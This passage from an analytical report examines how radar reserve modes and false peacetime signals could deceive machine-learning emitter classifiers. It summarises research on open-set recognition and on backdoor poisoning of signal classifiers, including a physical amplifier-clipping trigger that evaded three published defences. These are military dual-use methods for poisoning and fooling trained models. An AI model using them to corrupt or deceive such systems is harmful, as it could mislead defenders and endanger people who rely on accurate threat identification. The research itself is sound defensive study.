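A classifier with such a rule would behave much like the threat library in the earlier example, which labeled radar A's wartime signals unknown until radar B had used the same interval in peacetime. Open-set recognition can therefore protect against missing data, but it does little against false data that fills the gap.

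Some of this research has an explicit military motive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCJC*, want radars to recognise types of jamming that may appear only in wartime. The radar then faces the same problem that reserve modes pose to an enemy's receivers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Class Information-Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition*, warn that mistaking an unknown type of signal for a known one could seriously distort a threat assessment.

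### An unfamiliar radar

In *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the "unknown" option on pulses from three radars. Their classifier tells individual transmitters apart by the small, unintended differences between them. They trained it on 10,000 pulses from each of two radars, then tested it on 2,000 more from each and 20,000 from the unseen third radar. They repeated the test at four carrier frequencies.

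The method calculates a centre for each known radar and a score for how well each training pulse matches it. It accepts a new pulse only if its score falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores for that radar. This rejects roughly a tenth of the pulses from known radars to catch more of those from unknown ones.

On average, the classifier correctly identified 91.8 per cent of pulses from the two radars it was trained on. It rejected 87.6 per cent of the third radar's pulses and misidentified the rest as coming from one of the first two. The simplest alternative is to train an ordinary classifier and reject a pulse whenever the classifier's highest score is low. This method was about as accurate on pulses from the first two radars, but it rejected only 66.8 per cent of the third radar's pulses and misidentified the rest.

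Xu and colleagues explain that ordinary training teaches a network only to separate known classes, so it leaves no space between them for anything else. An unfamiliar pulse can then land well inside a known class and get a high score. Their own training procedure adds terms that pull the examples of each radar together and push the groups apart. When they removed those terms at one frequency, the rejection rate fell from 95.4 to 78.1 per cent.

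The test may have been easier than it looks because the third radar's pulses lasted 8.7 microseconds and the other two radars' lasted 9.8, so even a crude measurement could have separated them. The researchers added zeros to short samples to bring them all to a common length, which would have left about a tenth of each of the third radar's samples blank. A reserve mode with the usual pulse width could not be identified this way. The rejection rate also ranged from 76.9 to 95.4 per cent depending on the carrier frequency.

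A real receiver would also have to deal with many more radars. Scholl (2025), in *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, trained a network to distinguish 50 radar emitters with 97 per cent accuracy, using pictures of how each signal's frequencies change over time. Scholl also investigated two techniques for detecting emitters that were absent from training. In *Open-Set Specific Emitter Identification Based on CNN-FAN*, the recognition rate fell from 95 per cent when few of the classes in the test were new to 84 per cent when more of them were.

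False alarms make an "unknown" label less useful, because unfamiliar radars are normally rare. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 intercepted pulses come from a new radar. At Xu and colleagues' average rates, the classifier would label about nine of the ten "unknown". It would also fail to identify about 81 of the 990 familiar pulses, and if it labeled most of those "unknown" too, only about one in ten "unknown" pulses would come from a new radar. A receiver can reduce random errors by combining several pulses, as Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's does by taking a majority vote over ten decisions. But voting doesn't help if the classifier makes the same mistake on every pulse from a radar.

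### A familiar radar with an unfamiliar signal

Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments is closer to the case of a reserve mode, which usually belongs to a radar the enemy already knows. They trained classifiers on all three radars at 15,920 megahertz and tested them on the same radars at the other three frequencies. These classifiers had no "unknown" option, so every error was a signal matched to the wrong radar. The table shows the results for Xu and colleagues' own method, along with those for the unfamiliar radar.

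| What Xu and colleagues tested | Right name | "Unknown" | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar radar, simple score threshold | Not possible | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Unfamiliar radar, their own method | Not possible | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Familiar radars, training frequency (15,920 MHz) | 98.6% | No such option | 1.4% |
| Familiar radars, 16,220 MHz | 90.4% | No such option | 9.6% |
| Familiar radars, 16,340 MHz | 68.2% | No such option | 31.8% |
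| Familiar radars, 15,800 MHz | 65.1% | No such option | 34.9% |

The carrier frequency changed by less than 3 per cent in every case, yet the classifier was wrong about a third of the time at two of the three new frequencies. Three other classifiers did worse at every new frequency. One of them, a standard statistical method, was right only 52 per cent of the time at 15,800 megahertz, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

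The classifier did worst at 15,800 megahertz, the closest to the training frequency, so the size of the change doesn't explain the pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way their equipment split the band into channels. Recordings at 15,920 and 16,220 megahertz ended up with the same frequency offset, while the other two each had a different one. The classifier had therefore learned something about the receiving equipment as well as the radars. Correcting the offset might recover part of the loss, so the radars themselves may have gained less from changing frequency than the experiment suggests.

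The results also suggest that a defender's classifier might recognise a known transmitter in a reserve mode that nobody has recorded. A reserve mode changes the deliberate parts of a signal, such as its frequency and pulse pattern, but the same hardware still produces it, so the unintended differences between transmitters may survive. In this experiment they partly survived, since even the worst result was nearly twice as good as guessing. To use them, an air force would need earlier recordings of that particular radar set, and recordings of others of the same type might not be enough.

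Xu and colleagues tested the "unknown" option only at the frequency they had trained on, so their results do not show how many of the misnamed pulses at 15,800 megahertz the classifier would have rejected with that option. This matters a great deal for a pilot, because a wrong name may not give the warning that an unknown symbol does.

Changes at the receiving end can cause a classifier to make errors even if the radar's behavior stays the same. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that rejection thresholds may become unreliable when engineers move a classifier to another receiver, because the new hardware shifts the features of known transmitters and the confidence scores. It adds that most earlier open-set methods were tested on the same receiver or under weak changes.

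*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings that would allow better tests. The team recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios in three sessions over two days, and changed the radios' temperature in one session. Their first results come from training and testing within a single session. The best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, but results approached random guessing when the two were equally strong. These scores provide a baseline for measuring the effect of a change of day or temperature.

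A classifier that copes with poor reception won't necessarily cope with a new mode. *Radar working mode recognition based on self-attention multi-kernel dilated convolution network* (2026) describes a network that identifies the modes of a simulated airborne radar. Its accuracy peaked at 99.1 per cent in ideal conditions and was still 88.2 per cent when the pulse-loss and false-pulse rates were both 50 per cent. The network can evidently recognise damaged versions of patterns it has learned, but a reserve mode may use a pattern it hasn't learned, however clear the recording.

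Researchers distinguish between uncertainty caused by noise in the data and uncertainty caused by what the model has not learned. A reserve mode, a signal kept secret until wartime, should mainly raise the second kind. *ELC* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026), which received funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a radar pulse classifier that measures this second kind. The classifier sets aside part of its score for uncertainty instead of dividing the whole score among the known classes, and it gives no answer when the uncertainty is too high. It can also learn new pulses without changing the parts of the network that recognise old ones. On simulated radar pulses buried in noise 100 times stronger than the signal, leaving out the uncertain cases improved recall, the share of correct answers among those it gave, by up to 46 per cent. Those tests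 varied the noise and used types of pulse that the classifier had learned, so they are better evidence about faint signals than about reserve modes.

### Poison that starts in the transmitter

Salmi and Bogucka used an amplifier to put the trigger into the signal before anyone recorded it, and they had practical reasons for not altering stored files instead. They argue that an attacker who targets a stored data set has to get past security monitoring, may find the signals converted into another form, and may lose the benefit if the defenders notice the intrusion and restore a clean copy. The defenders have no clean copy to restore if the transmitter itself produces the poisoned signal.

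The researchers attacked a neural network that identifies modulation, the way a radio wave carries data. They simulated 10,000 short blocks of signal in 11 modulation schemes. The attack relies on a common defect of power amplifiers, which clip, or cut off, the peaks of a signal that is too strong for them. The attacker chose some of the blocks and pushed the points within 10 per cent of the amplifier's limit just over it. The amplifier clipped those points, and the distortion spread to the rest of the block. The signals then passed through a simulated radio channel with noise and fading, and the receiver applied its normal correction for clipping.

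The attacker relabeled the altered points as a chosen modulation scheme and trained the network on the whole collection, so the network learned to associate this kind of distortion with that scheme.

To use the backdoor, the attacker had to reproduce the distortion without knowing exactly what the amplifier would do. Salmi and Bogucka trained a second network to imitate the amplifier, using pairs of input and output signals. They fed it a normal block and an altered copy, and took the difference between the two outputs as an estimate of the trigger. The attacker then transmitted this estimate at the same time as a legitimate signal, so the two added together at the receiver.

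With 500 of the 10,000 blocks poisoned (5 per cent), the network gave the attacker's chosen label to about 95 per cent of the signals containing the trigger. Two earlier attacks that altered the stored data had to poison 12 and 15 per cent of it to do as well. Salmi and Bogucka's attack was also less affected by noise. It succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time at noise levels from six times the signal's strength to a tenth of it, while the older attacks fell below 80 and 70 per cent in the noisiest conditions. On signals without the trigger, the poisoned network's accuracy was within about 2 per cent of a clean network's, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the poisoning.

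Salmi and Bogucka then tried three published defences, and all of them failed:

| Defence | What it looks for | Sign of a backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A class that unusually small changes can produce | Anomaly index above 2 | 0.92 to 1.13 for all classes |
| STRIP | Inputs whose label stays the same when the defender disturbs them | Much lower variability than for clean inputs | 1.81 with the trigger, 1.83 without |
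| Activation clustering | Separate groups in the network's internal activity | Separation score above 0.4 | About 0.07 |

They suggest that the defences failed because clipping resembles natural distortion. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a fixed pattern that an attacker has added to the input, but an amplifier's distortion depends on the signal.

The attack shows that, at least in simulation, a transmitter can create a pattern that survives noise, fading and the receiver's corrections. A radar crew could create such a pattern, but it could not relabel the enemy's data or train the enemy's network, both of which Salmi and Bogucka's attacker did. Giving the attacker those powers also conflicts with their argument that access to the data set is impractical.

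The attack might still work without the false labels. Salmi and Bogucka mention several earlier backdoors against modulation classifiers that left the labels correct, but in those experiments the attacker altered signals after the receiver had recorded them. A radar crew would have to poison the signals physically and leave the labels correct, whereas the physical poisoning that researchers have tested used false labels. Attacks with correct labels usually need more poisoned examples, so the 5 per cent figure is probably too low for a radar crew's attack.

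### Retraining on clean data

A simpler defence, which Salmi and Bogucka did not test, is to train the poisoned network a little more on data that the defender trusts. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried it on ordinary photographs in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They added patterns such as a black square to some of the pictures, relabelled those pictures and trained three types of network. In several combinations of network and pattern, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 60 per cent of pictures with the pattern.

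Further training on a smaller set of clean pictures removed most of this effect without making the networks less accurate, but one type of network still gave the attacker's label to almost 20 per cent of pictures with the black square.

Clean data is hard to get for radar. Truong and colleagues set aside part of a collection of pictures before poisoning the rest, so their clean pictures showed the same subjects without the patterns. If a radar's owner chose every signal that an air force collected, the air force has no clean data to set aside and would need recordings from a captured radar or from combat.

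### Poisoned radar images

A poisoned model can also look better than a clean one if engineers test it on data from the same source as its training data. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows this with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from radar echoes. The experiment used MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of military vehicles, and a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. When trained on the original images of eight types of target, the model correctly identified 99.05 per cent of the test images.

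The researchers then altered images but left the central region, where the vehicle is, unchanged. A model trained on one poisoned version scored 99.3 per cent on test images with the same alteration and 92.7 per cent on clean ones. With another version, the scores were 99.86 and 82.2 per cent. An engineer who had only the second poisoned collection would have measured slightly higher accuracy than the clean model's and missed the error rate of almost 18 per cent on clean images. The nearest-mean classifier in the example with radars A and B had the same weakness.

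The damage was only partial, because the model still identified most of the clean images. The vehicles remained visible in the poisoned images, so the model could learn from the vehicles as well as from the altered surroundings. Recordings of a false radar mode would not contain the real mode for a model to learn from.

The original images have a related but unintended flaw. Every vehicle is in the centre, surrounded by background clutter, and the researchers warn that a model trained on them may do badly on real images with different backgrounds. An army could deliberately create an association between vehicle and background without altering anyone's files, for instance by parking one type of vehicle only on a certain kind of ground whenever a radar satellite was due. The experiment did not test this, and analysts with images from several places might notice the pattern.

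### Is poisoning harder than evasion?

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021) compared poisoning with evasion before most of these experiments. Strom, a US Marine Corps major, wrote it as a master's thesis with help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. He imagined an army that poisons an enemy's recognition program by posting correctly labelled but subtly altered pictures of its own vehicles online for the enemy to train on. The army could instead evade the program by changing the vehicles' camouflage once the program was in use. These options roughly correspond to sending misleading signals in peacetime (poisoning) and using a new signal in war (evasion).

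Strom's experiment was much simpler than that scenario. He generated two clusters of random points and used a standard statistical method to draw a straight line between them. For each target point, he calculated how far he would have to move it for the classifier to put it in the wrong cluster, and how far he would have to move a single training point to cause the same error. Over 10,000 trials, the change to the training point was on average 165 times larger. The poisoned classifiers were also only 77.5 per cent as accurate as before, a drop that engineers would be likely to notice. A similar comparison with another type of classifier gave no clear result because the attacks did not work reliably enough.

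The ratio depends on the rule that the attacker could change only one training point, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that poisoning is harder than evasion. If the nearest-mean classifier from the earlier example has 100 recordings of radar A, A's average has to move by 2 microseconds to move the boundary by 1. An outsider who controls one recording must change it by 200 microseconds, while the radar's owner, who controls all 100, can change each by 2. Evasion requires changing the wartime signal by 1 microsecond. The ratio of poisoning to evasion is therefore 200 to 1 for the outsider and only 2 to 1 for the owner.

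Strom also notes that military deception usually involves large, visible changes, such as covering a tank in foliage, and a false radar mode can be just as conspicuous.

He also found that his attacks worked considerably worse when the attacker knew only the general distribution of the training data than when the attacker had the data itself. A radar's owner normally cannot see the signals an enemy has collected, and so would be closer to the weaker position.

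### The untested case

None of these experiments involves an emitter that shapes its own peacetime signals while someone else records and labels them and trains a classifier on them. Salmi and Bogucka describe theirs as the first physical backdoor attack on modulation classification, and their attacker still controlled the labels and the training. If that description is right, no public research had tested the radar crew's situation by early 2026, though governments may have tested it in secret.

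The equipment for such a test is ordinary. One team could transmit from a set of software-defined radios like White and colleagues', and another could collect the signals and build a classifier with an "unknown" option. The transmitting team would choose its peacetime signals without seeing the other team's files, then switch to signals it had kept back. In some trials it would transmit false modes before the switch, and in others it would only keep the real mode off the air. The difference in the number of wrong names between the two kinds of trial would measure how much the false modes added to the effect of withholding the real one.

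## What changes when the enemy's library is a trained model?

False data can do more damage to a trained model than to a threat library, but the deceiver is less able to predict what that damage will be.

### Who supplies the examples

In most poisoning experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Salmi and Bogucka, the attacker controls a small share of the training data. A radar's owner, by contrast, supplies nearly all the genuine examples of that radar's signals, at least until it exports the radar or loses one to the enemy.

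Adding more collectors hardly changes this. According to Vedula and colleagues, several American intelligence centres contribute to the Air Force's database of foreign emitters, drawing on millions of signals from many kinds of platform. An attacker would ordinarily struggle to corrupt so many sources at once, but a radar crew can do it with one transmission because every collector in range records the same signal.

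Good recordings are also scarce. Vedula and colleagues think the need for large amounts of real training data may be the biggest obstacle to using machine learning in electronic warfare, because the available signals are often weak, unlabelled and out of date. An air force with a few dozen recordings of a rare missile radar needs to keep even the ones that look odd. Unlike a company building a face recognition program, it has few other places to find more examples.

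Checking labels against independent evidence, such as a photograph of the site, protects a model when a missile radar imitates a navigation radar, but not when the missile radar transmits in a false mode. In the second case, the evidence may even make analysts more confident in the recording, because it confirms that the signal came from the missile radar.

### Simulated examples

Engineers can rely less on the enemy's transmissions if they generate examples of modes that nobody has recorded. Rohde & Schwarz's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), a sponsored article, argues that real-world collection is unlikely ever to capture reserve modes. It recommends using software to create many variations of a signal, alongside real recordings that contain interference and fading. The company sells test equipment for this, but reserve modes are by definition hard to collect, because militaries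 avoid transmitting them before a war.

The enemy's engineers can use physics to help choose which variations to create. In the earlier example, missile radar A transmitted only at a pulse interval of 300 microseconds in peacetime and was meant to use 480 in wartime. An interval of 300 microseconds lets a radar measure distance unambiguously out to 45 kilometres. If other intelligence shows that A's missile can fly 70 kilometres, the radar probably needs an interval of at least 467 microseconds, unless it has another way to sort out late echoes. The engineers could therefore roughly guess the missing mode's interval without intercepting its signal.

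Suppose they add as many simulated examples of A as they have recordings, spread evenly between 300 and 500 microseconds. The nearest-mean classifier's average for A rises from 300 to 350, and the share of wartime signals it misclassifies as harmless radar B falls from 99.9 to 69 per cent. The nearest-neighbour classifier almost stops making this error, because some of the simulated examples are close to 480.

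In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) argues more broadly for adding scientific knowledge to learned models. Haigh, a consultant who has worked on AI for electronic warfare for decades, says these hybrids do better than models that learn from data alone, especially when data is limited or conditions change.

But simulation can repeat the deception if engineers believe the false mode and build their examples around it. If they instead try to cover everything a software-defined radar could transmit, they will spread A's examples across the signals of other radars, which causes the same confusion as stretching the ranges in a threat library. Vedula and colleagues also report that modelling these signals is difficult and expensive.

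### Finding and removing a false lesson

Analysts can delete a false row from a threat library, but a false lesson in a trained model is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In practice, libraries are untidy too. Vedula and colleagues found that each type of electronic warfare equipment analyses signals slightly differently and may use its own cut-offs, so it is hard to compare a new recording with an old entry. A specialist told them that loading data automatically into the tool for comparing modes produces many errors that people have to fix by hand. Some units still use an older version of the database because it holds information in formats that the newer one lacks.

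Engineers also don't have to search the weights if they have kept the recordings and can retrain the model without those of the false mode. Discovering that the mode is false is the hard part, whether they use a table or a model.

Even after that discovery, the model can be harder to repair than a library. If every recording of A was at 300, deleting them leaves the library with no entry for A, and the receiver reports A's signals as unknown. A classifier without an "unknown" option would label A's signals as another radar's. Engineers who reuse parts of an old model may also carry the error into the new one. Haigh recommends training most of a neural network before a mission, freezing that part, and retraining only the last layer in flight. If training on the false mode made the frozen part measure the wrong features, retraining the last layer may not fully correct the error.

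*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of whether an enemy could fool military AI in practice, provides some evidence that retraining can work quickly. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a model to find and identify vehicles in radar images, then added the simulated reflection of a metal corner reflector, which returns a strong echo, to each vehicle. The model's score fell from 57 to 32 per cent, then recovered to 56 per cent after they retrained it on images with the reflectors.

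That repair was possible because they had pictures of the real vehicles with the reflectors on them. A defender who uncovers a false radar mode, by contrast, has plenty of examples of the false signal but perhaps none of the true one.

### A wrong name or no name

A trained model can confidently label a missile radar as harmless, which may be the most dangerous change for a pilot. Existing threat libraries also misidentify radars. John Tranquilli, an engineer at the defence company BAE Systems, told Military Embedded Systems (*Cognitive electronic warfare*, 2017) that when a radar is new or behaves outside its known limits, existing systems may report it as unknown or misclassify it as another radar. Learned models therefore worsen an existing problem, and how much depends on how strictly the old system matched signals to its entries.

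An air force can also run a trained model alongside a library. When Lockheed Martin tested a trained identification model on an F-35, the pilot saw both its answers and those of the existing system, according to a company spokesperson cited in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026). If the library finds no match and the model labels the signal as something harmless, the disagreement is a warning. But someone has to notice it, and a busy pilot may trust the more specific answer.

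Other sensors provide a stronger check. Zhang and colleagues imagined an army hiding a valuable object from cameras, imaging radar and signal collectors at once, and concluded that a trick aimed at one sensor would probably fail against the others. For example, a photograph of missile launchers beside a supposed navigation radar can expose the error, whatever mode the radar uses.

A system that combines sensors badly can lose this advantage. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. An aircraft's software could similarly mistake a radar that changes mode for a new object. If it kept track of the transmitter's position, it could apply the old label to the new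 signal. Tracking position would not help against a radar that had just moved or had stayed silent until the war.

### Deceiving without feedback

A radar's owner usually can't see whether a false mode has worked. With a threat library, the owner can at least guess the effect, because enemy analysts who believe the signal will add it to the library. With a trained model, the owner also has to guess how training on the signal will change the model.

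A wrong guess about which false signal to send can help the enemy. When A split its peacetime transmissions between its ordinary interval of 400 microseconds and a false one of 300, the nearest-mean classifier mistook 69 per cent of A's wartime signals for B's. If the owner had chosen 500 instead of 300, the boundary would have moved to 525 and the classifier would almost never have made that mistake. Which way to shift the false interval is obvious with one measurement and two radars, but much less so with many measurements and hundreds of radars, especially if the owner doesn't know which radars are in the enemy's data.

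The owner could build a substitute for the enemy's model and practise on that. Zhang and colleagues found that substitutes work well for evasion, at least on small photographs. Their target model was 73 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker with a perfect copy reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18 per cent by using a substitute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have been so uniform that a close substitute was easy to build.

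Poisoning is harder to rehearse because the radar's owner would have to guess which transmissions the enemy had recorded, which simulated examples it had added and how often it retrained its model.

Rehearsing a deception can also give misleading results. Zhang and colleagues designed printed patterns to stop a model from finding a Jeep in drone video. Detection rates fell almost to zero when they added the patterns to images digitally. On a real Jeep, however, printed copies stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet. The researchers could see this failure because they controlled the drone and the model, but an enemy using the patterns to hide a Jeep would not have known about it.

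Withholding a mode depends less on such guesses. In another of their experiments, a program that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70 per cent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed for a different kind of speech program, but it shows that a crude change can greatly reduce accuracy even when the attacker knows nothing about the model. A force that knows little about the enemy's classifier therefore has reason to prefer a substantially different reserve mode to a carefully designed false one.

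### Equipment that learns during a mission

Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to let equipment adapt to an enemy's signals and counter them in flight. Trevithick describes several levels. The simplest systems record an unknown signal and partly process it for specialists. More capable ones would send the recording home and receive an update during the mission. The most ambitious would analyse the signal, choose a response and update themselves without help.

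Suppose an aircraft with such a system meets signal Z, the reserve mode from the first example. The system finds no match, but the steady beam suggests that a radar is tracking the aircraft. The system tries a jamming technique and compares the result with its prediction. If the beam stays on the aircraft, the system tries another technique. If the beam starts searching again, the system records that the technique may have worked and uses it the next time Z appears.

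The system can do all this without identifying the radar that sent Z. Tranquilli says BAE's approach judges the effect of jamming partly from the physics of what a radar must do to perform its task. The peacetime record therefore matters less, which makes both withheld and false modes somewhat less useful.

A hidden mode might then surprise the enemy for minutes instead of days, but the first encounter would still be dangerous. Haigh warns that a rare mode may prove fatal before the system has detected it several times, and argues that equipment must be able to learn from a single observation. Rohde & Schwarz suggest that a radar in a reserve mode might also adapt, by detecting that it faces a learning system and repeatedly changing its signal.

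Learning software might even expose a radar's reserve mode before a war. Vedula and colleagues recommend running such software over stored recordings to look for radars that analysts missed the first time. The search might find a reserve mode that a crew tested once, years ago, when nobody recognised the signal.

Fast learning also creates a new way to supply false data. The table below extends the nearest-mean example to a single new signal. Radar A has an average interval of 400 microseconds in the enemy's data, and B has 600. One version of the classifier gives the new signal the same weight as each of 1,000 earlier recordings of A. The other learns quickly by giving it as much weight as all 1,000 together. Both label the signal as A's because it is closer to A's average. The percentages show how often each version would then mistake A's wartime signals, with intervals of around 480 microseconds,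 for B's.

| | After one false signal at 200 | After one genuine signal at 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Fast learner | 99.9% | 0.003% |

The fast learner gains the most from a genuine signal, but a false one also does it the most harm. A real system should be more cautious than this, but its designers must still decide how much one signal should count.

The enemy could also corrupt what the system learns about jamming. A radar crew could pretend to lose its target whenever the aircraft used a particular technique, so that the system came to rely on that technique, and then ignore it in a serious attack. This is an inference from how such systems learn, not a documented case. The deception would have an advantage over peacetime poisoning because the crew could tell from the aircraft's response whether it was working.

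Haigh argues that because these systems change after delivery, testers should examine how they learn as well as the finished model. She would test learning rate, robustness to variations in the data and the ability to judge confidence, among other qualities. Testers could add planted signals to those trials. Designers could also limit the damage from such signals by not keeping what a system learned in flight until analysts had checked it, though the system might then encounter the same unfamiliar signal again without having learned from it.

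### What was flying by 2026

Fighter aircraft had flown with trained models by 2026, but the best-documented model learned on the ground, between flights. Lockheed Martin tested this F-35 model in Nevada under the name Project Overwatch. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the model resolved ambiguities about which emitters the aircraft was detecting. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight.

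The announcement included no error rates, and Trevithick notes that the time from collecting the data to reloading the aircraft is unknown. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin paid for the project from its own research budget rather than under a specific Air Force programme. The demonstration succeeded, but it does not show that F-35 squadrons had the model.

An upgrade for older aircraft was further along. Raytheon's CADS gives an existing radar warning receiver a small computer that runs AI models. Raytheon announced the end of flight testing in February 2025, according to European Security & Defence. The receiver was already in use on more than 600 aircraft, including F-16 fighters and C-130 transports, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Raytheon's partner Deepwave (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had delivered the first production units of its hardware and that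 the US Air National Guard had deployed CADS on F-16s. These are suppliers' claims, and they describe a system that identifies and ranks threats in real time, which a model can do without learning anything new in flight.

The US Air Force also requested $44.3 million for a new programme in the 2026 financial year, according to HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*, a summary of a budget document. In 2021 Vedula and colleagues judged that the use of AI in this field was in its infancy. In June 2026 Haigh was still advising developers to approach fully cognitive systems in small steps.

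Retraining the model on the ground gives people a chance to stop a false signal before the model learns from it. But if retraining takes minutes and checking a signal against other intelligence takes days, commanders will be tempted to load the new model before the check is finished.

### Is the Second World War a useful guide?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the US military's experience of electronic warfare in the Second World War could help it to field AI that an enemy may be able to defeat. During the war, both sides kept finding ways to counter each other's radio and radar equipment. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a history by Alfred Price that it mattered how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew the device and supplied a replacement.

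By one estimate, a modern force would need days to weeks to develop a software patch or new tactics, then hours to install the software and weeks to train people. The time needed to notice the attack varies widely and depends partly on luck.

The comparison suits reserve modes fairly well. In the 2022 F-35 case, the pilots knew at once that the aircraft had failed to identify a radar, and specialists could correct the data. It suits poisoning less well, because a poisoned model may not appear to have failed. A pilot whose display wrongly shows a harmless navigation radar doesn't know that something is wrong, unlike a radar operator whose screen fills with false echoes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for any attack that hides something, since such attacks are meant to go unnoticed.

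They also say that retraining a model against a known attack is often trivial. Combat would provide genuine recordings of a poisoned radar's wartime mode, but a few might not be enough. If the nearest-mean classifier had learned from 1,000 recordings of A at 300 microseconds, it would need another 500 at 480 microseconds to bring its error rate down to even 50 per cent. Engineers could avoid that delay by deleting the false recordings, but they would first have to know which ones were false.

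The RAND study makes the historical comparison only briefly and does not test it against particular wartime devices. Its experiments covered attacks that hide objects, not poisoning or decoys, and used voice recordings instead of radar signals, partly to keep the work unclassified.

Their lesson about withdrawing a defeated device is still useful because it raises the question of what would replace the model. They considered training several models on separate parts of the data and keeping some in reserve. When they split the data among three models, each was only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all of it. Reserve models trained on poisoned recordings would also learn the same false information. An ordinary threat library would contain the false recordings too, but it would be more likely to report the wartime signal as unknown.

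## What does hiding or faking signals cost the side that does it?

If a crew may not transmit its radar's wartime mode where an enemy can record it, the crew has few chances to practise with that mode, and engineers have few chances to find its faults. Secrecy can also confuse allies and make a force look weaker than it is. The force faces most of these problems every year but gets the main benefit only if there is a war, so it has to decide how long a secret is worth keeping.

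### Training and testing

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon kept completely secret tends to perform badly, and may not work at all, if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Holmes, who teaches maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, takes the idea from Bradley Fiske, an American admiral who argued a century ago that only an expert can get the most out of a fighting machine. Holmes argues generally and doesn't cite a secret weapon that failed for this reason.

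Crews can do some of their practice on a simulator, and engineers can run the transmitter into a device that absorbs its energy or switch the radar on in a shielded room. These tests show whether the circuits produce the right pulses, but engineers learn much less from them about how the mode copes with rain, hills, real aircraft and other transmitters nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that badly coordinated electronic warfare can harm friendly forces, and that commanders can't always prevent such harm. A radar that switches to an unused frequency in war might interfere with a friendly radio that nobody has operated beside it.

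The evidence is better for a related practice, radio silence. McGovern (2025) writes in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* that when US Army units restrict their transmissions, commanders have less control over movement and receive fewer updates. Units are also more likely to fire on one another if they switch off the system that shows where friendly vehicles are.

Practice can reduce these losses. During a 1988 exercise in Germany, the 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles over 150 kilometres in 42 hours under radio silence. It had rehearsed the move and posted military police and staff officers at the halts to keep traffic moving.

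Reserve modes are harder to train for than silence. A crew that rehearses a reserve mode in the open gives the enemy the recording it needs, whereas a division can rehearse silence in front of an enemy and reveal little.

A false mode can make the problem worse, because the crew spends its exercises practising with a mode it doesn't intend to use in combat. Under fire, it may repeat the habits it learned in those exercises. The owner can reduce this risk by giving both modes the same controls and display, so that only the transmitted signal differs.

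### Allies and the owner's own models

Allies can record a false signal as easily as an enemy can. In the earlier example, an ally that trained a nearest-mean classifier on missile radar A's false peacetime signals would, like the enemy, mistake A for radar B almost every time in war. If B were an enemy radar instead of a harmless one, the ally might attack A.

The deceiving side's own aircraft also need to recognise its radars. If its engineers train a classifier on recordings from exercises, the classifier will learn the false mode unless someone gives them the true one, and the people who know the true mode may not be allowed to share it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the American political scientists Green and Long describe how special access programmes restrict some US military secrets to a short list of people. Even in classified war games, many players lack access to all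 the relevant programmes. One American wargamer called the secret weapons in these games "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work.

The owner can fix the data more easily than the enemy can. It has the radar, so it can record the true mode in a shielded room and give the recordings to its own engineers and allies. But loading the correct data onto hundreds of aircraft puts the secret at risk, because any of them might crash in enemy territory. The owner could hold back the correct files until war begins, but loading an update takes days, so friendly aircraft might still have the wrong data during the first days of fighting, when a reserve mode is probably most useful.

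### Deterrence

A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Green and Long compare the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a nuclear attack because nobody has told the Americans about it. If a government announces a secret weapon without proof, its enemy may not believe it, but demonstrating the weapon helps the enemy counter it.

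A side that hides what it can do may lose a lot if the secret gets out. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would make them harder to hear. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States took years to regain even part of this ability.

Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), examine when states accept this cost. They write that most earlier work emphasised how little incentive states had to reveal such capabilities. They qualify this view for long peacetime competitions, in which a state may gain politically from letting a rival know its strength. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that could be duplicated and that the rival may be unable to counter.

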